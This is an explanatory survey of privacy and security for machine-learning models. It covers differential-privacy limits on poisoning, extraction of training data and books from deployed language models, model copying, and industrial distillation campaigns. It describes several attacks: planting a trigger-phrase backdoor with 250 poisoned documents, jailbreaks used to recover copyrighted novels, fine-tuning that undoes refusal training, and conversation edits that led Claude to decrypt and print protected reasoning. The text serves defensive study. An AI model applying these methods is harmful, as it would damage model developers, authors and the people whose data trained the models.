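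On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, altering ten points had no significant effect, although the theorem would have allowed the attacker's cost to fall by up to 63%. The attacks fell short of the bound in all the experiments, and Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons. The proof uses only the definition of differential privacy, so a proof for a particular training method might give a tighter bound. The attacks may also have been too weak. The gap between the attacks and the bound narrowed as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

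### Two hundred and fifty documents

The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on ordinary language models also depend on the number, though one might expect a few bad documents to matter less among billions of good ones. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

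Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for a model with 600 million weights. The backdoor was about equally strong in both. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The number also mattered more than the share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them.

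Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and attackers may need more documents for subtler behaviour. But 250 web pages are easy to publish, and at ε = 1 the theorem gives no protection against that many, because the factor is e<sup>250</sup>. A developer would need ε = 0.004 per document to keep the factor down to 2.7. VaultGemma has ε = 2 per sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the average poisoned document was longer than one sequence.

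A differentially private language model might still resist the attack, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of each poisoned document and adds noise. Souly and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy, so their results do not show whether it would have helped. The private GPT-2 models that failed to learn repeated facts in experiments by Ramesh and colleagues might well have failed to learn a backdoor too. VaultGemma, however, did learn repeated facts, and a developer cannot easily train a model to learn repeated facts but not repeated poison.

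### Certificates for single predictions

A developer can use differential privacy to certify individual predictions against limited poisoning. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer to a given input would have been the same even if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of training records.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023) derived such certificates for federated learning in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. The server clips each user's update and adds noise, so the guarantee covers everything one user contributes. A malicious user therefore counts once, whether they poison one record, poison all of them or manipulate the update itself, but an attacker who registers many fake users counts once for each.

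Let F<sub>A</sub> be the model's confidence in its preferred label, averaged over the randomness of training, and F<sub>B</sub> its average confidence in the runner-up. With δ = 0, *k* malicious users can shrink F<sub>A</sub> by at most a factor e<sup>kε</sup> and raise F<sub>B</sub> by at most the same factor. The answer therefore cannot change while F<sub>A</sub>/F<sub>B</sub> is greater than e<sup>2kε</sup>. Solving for *k*, and allowing for δ, Xie and colleagues certify the prediction against any number of malicious users below

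$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}$$

If the two confidences are 90% and 5% and δ is negligible, the prediction is safe from one malicious user at ε = 1 and from 14 at ε = 0.1. But lowering ε adds noise, which reduces the model's confidence. If the confidences at ε = 0.1 were only 40% and 35%, the formula would not certify the prediction against even one malicious user.

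Xie and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR and a collection of tweets. Predictions could be certified against more attackers with moderately strong privacy than with weak privacy, but against fewer with very strong privacy. Differences between the users' data also reduced the number of attackers that could be tolerated, because they made the model less accurate. The limit on the attacker's cost, which Xie and colleagues adapted from Ma and colleagues, always became stricter with more privacy. Real attacks came close to that limit when there were few malicious users or the attack was strong, which suggests that the gap in the earlier experiments was partly due to weak attacks.

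*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains stricter certificates for DP-SGD by using the whole curve of ε and δ instead of one point on it. Imagine training a great many models on the same data with fresh noise each time, and letting them vote on an image. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the winning label's share of the votes and p<sub>2</sub> the runner-up's, and let δ(ε) be the smallest δ with which the guarantee holds at each ε when the attacker changes R records. The vote cannot change if

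$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) > 1$$

The left-hand term is the lowest share of votes that poisoning can leave the winner with. The other term is the lowest possible share of votes for labels other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead. The calculation treats each mix of added and removed records separately, which gives a better result than assuming the worst of all mixes at once.

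The experiments used DP-SGD to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained image classifier on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with σ = 3 and batches of 128. According to the paper, each step at this noise level behaves much like adding plain Gaussian noise, so the size of the certificates can be estimated. After eight passes over CIFAR-10, a label that wins 99% of the votes is safe from an attacker who adds or removes up to about 48 records in the training set of 50,000. The same training run has ε of roughly 0.15 at δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, and from that pair alone the formula of Xie and colleagues would certify safety against only about 15 changed records. More passes weaken the certificate because each one uses the data again.

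To defend against backdoors, the method also adds noise to the image when the model is used. The combined certificate holds against an attacker who poisons the training data and adds a trigger to the image, as long as the trigger changes the image only slightly. The paper compares DP-SGD with a simpler defence called Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the data into, say, 100 parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. A poisoned record can therefore corrupt only the model trained on its part.

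The paper also corrects an error in earlier certificates by Liu and co-workers. They assumed that a whole group of poisoned records could move the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping norm, but each record can move it by that much, so they claimed more robustness than they had proved.

These certificates need noise that reduces accuracy, and the developer has to train many models to estimate the votes. That much training is practical for a small image classifier, but hardly for a language model that takes months to train once.

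## Restricting queries to protect training data

A developer who has trained a model without differential privacy can still control what its users see. A query limit caps the number of questions users may ask. Coarser answers leave out detail, for example by giving a label without a confidence score or by rounding a number. A filter blocks particular answers or refuses particular questions. Owners of statistical databases used all three methods before anyone applied them to neural networks, and what each method guarantees is clearest in databases.

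### Two averages and one salary

Suppose a company lets its staff query a salary database, but only for averages over at least 40 people. An employee asks for the average salary of all 50 staff, which is $60,000, and then for the average of everyone except the finance director, which is $58,000. The salaries add up to $3,000,000 with the director and $2,842,000 without, so the director earns $158,000. The minimum group size does not prevent this differencing attack, because both groups have more than 40 people. A limit of one query per employee does not prevent it either if two employees compare their answers.

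Coarser answers give some protection. If the database rounds averages to the nearest $1,000, the same two answers show only that the director earns between $108,500 and $207,500. But an attacker can ask about many other overlapping groups and combine the results.

The company could instead refuse the second question. It would then have to check every new question against all the answers it had given to anyone, and a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose a database has revealed that three people earn $150,000 in total, and someone asks for the highest of the three salaries. If the highest is $50,000, all three must earn that amount, so the database refuses. It would have answered for almost any other figure, so the refusal reveals all three salaries.

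*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar leak from the filters that developers use to clean training data. Such a filter may remove one record only if a second is present, and an attacker can use this to determine with high confidence whether the second record was in the data.

### Too many answers that are too accurate

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that combining query answers can expose most of a database, even if every answer is slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a simple model. Each of n people has a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in a given group have the disease. Each answer may be wrong by up to E people.

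Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group and then finds a list of guesses that matches every answer to within E. Any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

1. If the list were wrong about more than 4E people, it would either miss more than 2E people who have the disease or wrongly include more than 2E who do not.
2. Among those missed or wrongly included people, the list's count would differ from the true count by more than 2E.
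3. But the attacker asked about that group too. The database's answer was within E of the true count, and the list fits the answer to within E, so the two counts can differ by at most 2E.

If every answer is off by up to 5% of n, the attacker still learns at least 80% of the secrets. However, the attack has to query every possible group of people, and even 50 people form about a million billion groups, so nobody could carry it out on a large database.

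Dinur and Nissim's other attack is practical because it needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and a standard optimisation method finds the guesses quickly. However, it requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √n. The number of wrong guesses is then at most proportional to E². In a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so answers accurate to within 10 people would let the attacker learn all but on the order of 100 secrets. Questions about ordinary combinations of attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can be enough, without naming anyone.

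*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes the use of such methods to reconstruct data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. For its 2010 statistics, the US Census Bureau swapped some records and kept the details secret, but its own test attack succeeded far more often than its scientists expected, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*.

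A restriction that stops reconstruction may still fail to protect individuals. Suppose a database answers every question from the same random half of its records and doubles the result. The errors are then around √n or larger, and no attacker can recover three-quarters of the secrets, because half of them don't affect the answers. But the answers may reveal everything about the people in the chosen half.

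### Noise that averages out

If a database adds fresh random noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat the question and average the answers. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If each answer is off by about 10 people, averaging 100 answers cuts the error to about 1 person. The database can store its first answer and reuse it, but the attacker can reword the question, for instance by asking about people "over 40" and then about everyone except those "aged 40 or under".

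The composition rule of differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε of every answer, so a query limit provides a privacy guarantee when every answer contains the right amount of noise. The limit has to apply to all users combined, since they can pool their answers. Without noise, a limit guarantees very little, as two exact averages were enough to reveal the director's salary.

Because of post-processing, a model trained with differential privacy needs no such limit. The noise entered its weights during training and stays the same for every query. Someone who repeats a query 100 times learns more precisely what the noisy model computes, but gets no closer to the model that training without noise would have produced. Adding noise to an ordinary model's answers does not protect it in this way, because its weights still contain everything it memorised.

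### Hiding a classifier's confidence

LiRA and the loss-threshold attack both use the model's confidence in the correct label. Suppose a classifier is 99.9% confident that a training photograph shows a horse and 97% confident about a new one. A service that returns only the label returns "horse" for both, so these attacks don't get the confidence values they need. A defence called MemGuard still returns confidences but distorts them without changing the label. In tests, it reduced the usual membership inference attacks to the accuracy of random guessing.

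Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that the labels alone can reveal membership. The simplest such attack, known as the gap attack, answers "member" whenever the model gets the label right. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training data} - \text{accuracy on new data}}{2}$$

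If a model is right about 100% of its training records and 70% of new ones, the attack is 65% accurate with one query per record.

Their stronger attacks also measure how much an attacker can alter a record before the label changes. Training tends to leave a wide margin around the training records, so a member's label usually survives larger changes. For the simplest classifiers, this margin gives exactly the same information as the confidence score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues reasoned that this would be roughly true of neural networks too, in which case an attacker could rebuild the hidden score from a series of labels.

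The table gives the accuracy of three attacks on models trained on hospital records, shopping histories, location histories and census data. The label-only attack added random noise to each record and used 10,000 queries.

| Training data | Gap attack | Attack using confidences | Same attack against MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
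| Purchase (shopping histories) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (location histories) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census data) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The 50% attack accuracy against MemGuard should have made its developers suspicious, because an attacker who sees the distorted confidences also sees the label, and the label alone is enough for 73.9% accuracy on the hospital records. The defence seemed to work because its developers tested it with attacks tuned to undefended models. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect rounding the confidences, or returning only the highest few, to fail too, because the attacker still sees the label.

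Hiding confidence scores does force attackers to make more queries. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images, label-only attacks with fewer than 100 queries per image beat the gap attack by four percentage points. With about 2,500 queries per image, they matched the best attack that used confidence scores, and a combination of methods with about 12,500 queries did better. Commercial services charge about $0.10 per thousand queries, so 2,500 queries cost $0.25. An attacker interested in one patient could easily afford that, but checking a million people would cost $250,000.

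These experiments used small models that fitted their training data much better than new data, and measured only average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks find few members at low false-positive rates. Hiding confidences may therefore prevent many of the most reliable membership inferences, but only until attackers find a better method, and *OSLO* itself proposes a label-only attack that needs a single query. Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced membership inference. Both change how a model is trained, and they made the models considerably less accurate.

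### Filters for memorised text

Language model providers also differ in how much detail they return. According to Liu, Evans and Xiong's *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), users could see the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but none for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. Withholding probabilities makes it harder to tell which passages a model has memorised, but the text it returns can still reveal them. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports recovering masked API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services, from three deployed models that returned only text.

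A provider can instead filter the text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, has offered an option to block suggestions that share about 150 characters with public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to find out what even a perfect one would miss. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the last few tokens, say ten, would then match a sequence in the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

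The filter stores the sequences compactly. It never misses a stored sequence, but it sometimes blocks phrases that aren't in it. For an 800-gigabyte training set, it took up 40.5 gigabytes when it covered all sequences and 1.6 gigabytes when it covered only those that occur more than once, which models are most likely to memorise. Ippolito and colleagues found no loss of performance on other tasks.

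Such a filter guarantees that the model never outputs a stored sequence word for word, but not that the information in the sequence stays private. When the filter blocked the exact continuation, the models often produced a near-copy with a spelling mistake, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". Copilot's filter stopped it from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but when the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote out the function with French names. A French programmer might write such a prompt without meaning to evade the filter. When Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies as well as exact ones in the output of unfiltered models, they found up to twice as much memorised text, although they warn that their measure of similarity is imprecise.

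Near-copies matter even more for private facts than for prose. A filter that blocks "the locker code is 58213" may allow "locker code: 5-8-2-1-3", which is just as useful to a thief. A telephone number may also be shorter than the sequences the filter checks, and checking shorter ones would block many ordinary phrases. An exact filter can itself leak information. If an attacker gets the model to repeat a chosen sentence and the service blocks it, the attacker learns that the sentence was probably in the training data.

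### What researchers extracted from deployed models

Most providers also train their models to decline requests for protected text. In 2023 this seemed to work well for ChatGPT, which appeared to reveal about 50 times less training data than any earlier model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then found a type of prompt that made it drop its chat style and output training text 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. On open models, the amount of new memorised text was still growing almost in proportion to the number of queries after hundreds of billions of tokens. A query limit would therefore have reduced extraction but not prevented it.

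In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening words of a book and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. Two of the models required a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The costs exclude the search for a jailbreak.

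| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they do not rank the models by safety. They do show that refusals can work in part. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted a request it had earlier declined. Most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10% of the text or less. The researchers also tried a novel published after the models' training and recovered none of it, which supports the view that the other text came from memory. They told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, but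 the method still worked on some of the systems after that period.

Popular novels are an easy target because many copies circulate online. A medical note that appears once in the training data would be much harder to extract. The results are more informative about the safeguards, which failed to protect a memorised book in three of the four models.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can undo the model's training to refuse. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used such services to train GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. The fine-tuned models reproduced exact passages of up to about 460 words, even from authors whose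 work was not in the fine-tuning data.

The paper's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker evidence. Cooper (2026), who also co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the figure counts any match of five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Researchers usually require about 37 words, because shorter matches can arise by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, from which a capable model could rebuild short phrases. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the original paper treats as almost no extraction. Cooper also objects that the paper did not test books published after the models were trained.

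Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. A breakdown by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues supports both sides. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, 77% of the matched words were in matches of five to nine words, but for *Coraline*, matches of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book. Cooper estimates that the experiments cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book, which is far more than the price of a copy. That weakens the claim that readers could use such a model instead of buying books, though the cost matters less when the target is secret information that is not for sale.

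### Whether the restrictions are worth having

The best argument for query control is that it works on existing models. A provider can add a filter or withhold probabilities without retraining, and can change the rules on the day someone reports a new attack. Filters can also protect text that appears in thousands of documents, such as a famous novel or a leaked password list. Differential privacy usually gives a guarantee for each document separately, which does little to protect such text, but a filter can block the exact text however often it occurs.

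Liu, Evans and Xiong propose measuring protection by the number of queries an attacker would need. A service has a security level of b bits if the attacker needs at least 2<sup>b</sup> attempts on average to obtain any protected passage of a given length. If the best single attempt succeeds with probability p, then b = −log<sub>2</sub> p, so a chance of one in 1,024 gives 10 bits. They estimated this for passages from books and the open model Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, assuming an attacker who knows the text before each passage and chooses the best possible sampling settings. At 32 bits, or about four billion attempts, 20% of passages were extractable. Further training to follow instructions and avoid verbatim copying reduced this to 0.4%, and limits on what the service reveals reduced it to 0.03%.

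Such an estimate is useful for comparing defences, but it does not prove that a service is safe. It covers only exact copies of known passages, and it assumes, based on experiments, that the original preceding text makes the best prompt. An attacker who will accept any protected passage also needs far fewer attempts. With a million passages at 32 bits each, the guaranteed minimum falls from four billion attempts to about 4,300.

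These restrictions also hinder honest users. Hiding confidence scores withholds information that a radiologist may need, such as whether a classifier is 51% or 99% confident that a scan shows a tumour. A strict query limit hinders a hospital with thousands of scans as much as an attacker, and a filter for copied text may stop a model from quoting a statute to a lawyer.

Query control also gives no protection once a model's weights are public. Earlier work cited by Ahmed and colleagues extracted the entire first Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Training an open model to refuse also gives little protection. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared two public versions of the largest Llama 3.1 and found that the version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost none of the text that the original did. After they fine-tuned it on novels by Haruki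 Murakami, it reproduced most of that text.

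## Restricting queries to prevent copying of the model

A company may spend a large sum training a model and then sell its answers for a fraction of a cent each. In model extraction, an attacker rebuilds the model from those answers, paying only for the queries. This mainly harms the owner, who loses a trade secret and perhaps customers. It harms the people in the training data only if the copy makes a privacy attack easier. Differential privacy protects only individual records, so the owner must rely on query control, which NIST recommends while warning that capable attackers can get around it.

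### What counts as a copy

The most ambitious attackers want the model's exact parameters, but its answers seldom determine these completely. For example, if two units in a neural network swap places along with all their connections, the network gives the same answers, so no query can reveal which arrangement the owner has.

A more realistic aim is a copy that gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, mistakes included. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, call this fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy, which is how well the copy performs a task. A spammer who wants to get past a filter needs fidelity, because the spammer is looking for the filter's mistakes. A competitor usually needs only accuracy, and would welcome a copy that corrected some of the original's errors.

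Competitors can copy a model's accuracy through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can have a different size and design, and the attacker never learns the teacher's weights. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

### Three answers, three unknowns

For simple models, finding the exact parameters can be a school algebra problem, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed with logistic regression. This classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability. With two inputs,

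$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

The attacker can undo the conversion, because ln(p/(1 − p)) equals w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b. Each confidence score therefore gives a linear equation in the three unknowns w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and b. Suppose a lender's model gives the probability that an applicant will repay, based on income (x<sub>1</sub>) and existing debt (x<sub>2</sub>) in suitable units. The attacker submits data for three invented applicants.

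| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | Confidence returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.89% | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 73.11% | 1 | w<sub>1</sub> + b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 11.92% | −2 | w<sub>2</sub> + b = −2 |

The solution is w<sub>1</sub> = 2, w<sub>2</sub> = −1 and b = −1, which gives the attacker a copy of the model. For a real applicant with x<sub>1</sub> = 2 and x<sub>2</sub> = 1, the attacker can calculate a total of 2 and a repayment probability of 88.1% without querying the lender.

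Copying a logistic regression with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data the owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions for a range of public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, the average attack would have cost about two cents. They also trained a model on Amazon's service to recognise handwritten digits, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents.

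The attack also copied small neural networks. Their equations cannot be solved directly, so the attacker has to train the copy until it reproduces the original's confidence scores. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

Decision trees, which classify by a series of questions, can't be copied by solving equations. An attacker can instead use the confidence score, which often differs between the tree's end points, to tell which path an input took, then change one part of the input at a time to find where the path changes. Copying a credit-scoring tree on the service BigML took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when the attacker also submitted incomplete inputs. BigML accepted these for customers' convenience, but they let the attacker explore the tree from the top.

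### Coarser answers

Rounding does little to stop the attack on the lender's model. If the lender rounds its confidences to whole percentages, the attacker gets 27%, 73% and 12% and calculates weights of 1.99 and −1.00 and a constant of −0.99. Rounding to the nearest 10% gives a poor copy (1.69, −1.35 and −0.85), but the attacker can improve it by sending more applicants.

If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", with approval above 50%, each answer shows only which side of a line the applicant falls on, but the attacker can still find the line. With x<sub>2</sub> fixed at 0, the model refuses at x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and approves at x<sub>1</sub> = 1. Repeatedly testing the midpoint halves the interval each time, and ten halvings locate the crossing, at 0.5, to within a thousandth. The same search with x<sub>2</sub> = 1 finds a crossing at x<sub>1</sub> = 1, and the two points determine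 the line. This takes a little over 20 queries instead of three. The answers never reveal the confidences, because doubling both weights and the constant would change the confidences but leave every decision the same.

On real datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this kind of search, 50 times as many as with confidences. A quicker method, which trains a copy, queries the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and trains again, reached over 99% agreement after 827 queries on average. For neural networks and models with several labels, hiding the confidences multiplied the number of queries by up to 100. This increase is a real obstacle to copying a large model, but it raises the price of copying a simple one only from about two cents to about a dollar.

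### When a copy endangers the people in the data

Extraction can be the first step of a privacy attack. Fredrikson and co-workers reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the image that the model most confidently assigns to a given person. Through a query interface, this takes about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for a model that recognises 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first used 41,216 queries to copy such a model, then ran the search on the copy, which they could query without limit. They recovered all 40 faces as clearly as if they had held the original model. A limit of 100,000 queries would therefore stop the direct attack before it recovered a fifth face, but would not stop the attack through a copy.

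A few types of model contain training records. Kernel logistic regression compares each input with stored training examples, so an attacker who solves for its parameters also solves for those examples. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable handwritten digits from one such model. Amazon's service leaked the distribution of its training data. It sorted numerical inputs into bins that each held an equal number of training records, so an attacker could work out the distribution by locating the bin edges.

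### The last layer of a production language model

An attacker cannot solve for all the weights of a large language model in this way, because there are too many of them and the model's inputs are tokens, which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recovered one complete layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

Before predicting a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. The last layer, a table of weights, converts these into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. One Llama model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096.

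Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns of weights. In a model with h = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, two prompts might give two unrelated lists of five scores, but every later list would be a combination of those two, such as twice the first minus the second. An attacker can learn h by collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, this method gave 2,048, the correct value. The lists also determine the table of weights up to a change of coordinates, and Carlini and colleagues proved that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable.

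No provider that they knew of returned the full list of scores, but they could rebuild it using two features of OpenAI's interface. One returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers add up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to make the model favour a certain word. An attacker could use the bias to raise a few unlikely tokens into the top five and read their log probabilities. Within one answer, two tokens' log probabilities differ by exactly as much as their biased scores, so subtracting the bias gave the difference between their original scores. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the whole list.

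Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden dimensions, h, were 1,024 and 2,048. For the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found h for under $200 and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the weights afterwards. One layer cannot work as a model by itself, but h is a clue to the model's total size, which providers often keep secret.

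OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Query control works well in such a case because the attack depended on a combination of features that few customers need. Copying a model by distillation requires only the ordinary answers that every customer pays for, so providers can't prevent it by removing a feature.

### Recognising a distiller

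Providers try to recognise distillers by how they use a service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also looks for requests that make the model write out its reasoning, and for accounts that share payment methods or coordinate the timing of their requests.

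In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic volumes typical of a large enterprise.

Many of these signals appear only in the combined traffic. If 1,000 accounts each send 100 variations of a prompt, the provider receives 100,000 suspicious prompts, but every account looks like a small customer. The provider has to link the accounts first. Distillers make this difficult by buying access through resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations", and by spreading requests over several cloud platforms, so that each platform handles only part of the campaign. According to Anthropic, one such network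 ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Linking accounts on weaker evidence would catch more distillers, but it would also catch honest people who share a network or a reseller.

### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models.

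| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day over a month, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected this campaign if the traffic had been evenly spread. A limit of 100 would have forced the companies to open 160,000 accounts and made the service useless to most paying developers.

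However, the traffic was not evenly spread. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account. A limit per account might have hindered Moonshot more than the others, at least until it opened more accounts.

Anthropic says that it identified the companies with high confidence. It cites network addresses, details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic, which matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because the post describes the records without reproducing them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on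 chips.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a September 2026 advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three companies, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The advisory is not reliable in every detail. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1.

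It is harder to establish how much the companies gained than how much they collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure, because the teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse and using them well is a research problem. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. Legislators have already begun to act. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter such copying, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

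### Withholding the reasoning

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points, but the comparison does not show how much a student gains from the summaries.

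*Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, describes the company's main new defence, which protects this reasoning. Claude's interface returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer cannot read the block but sends it back with the next message so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Distillers got round the encryption by editing the conversation before the block, which could lead Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The interface now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed since the model produced the block.

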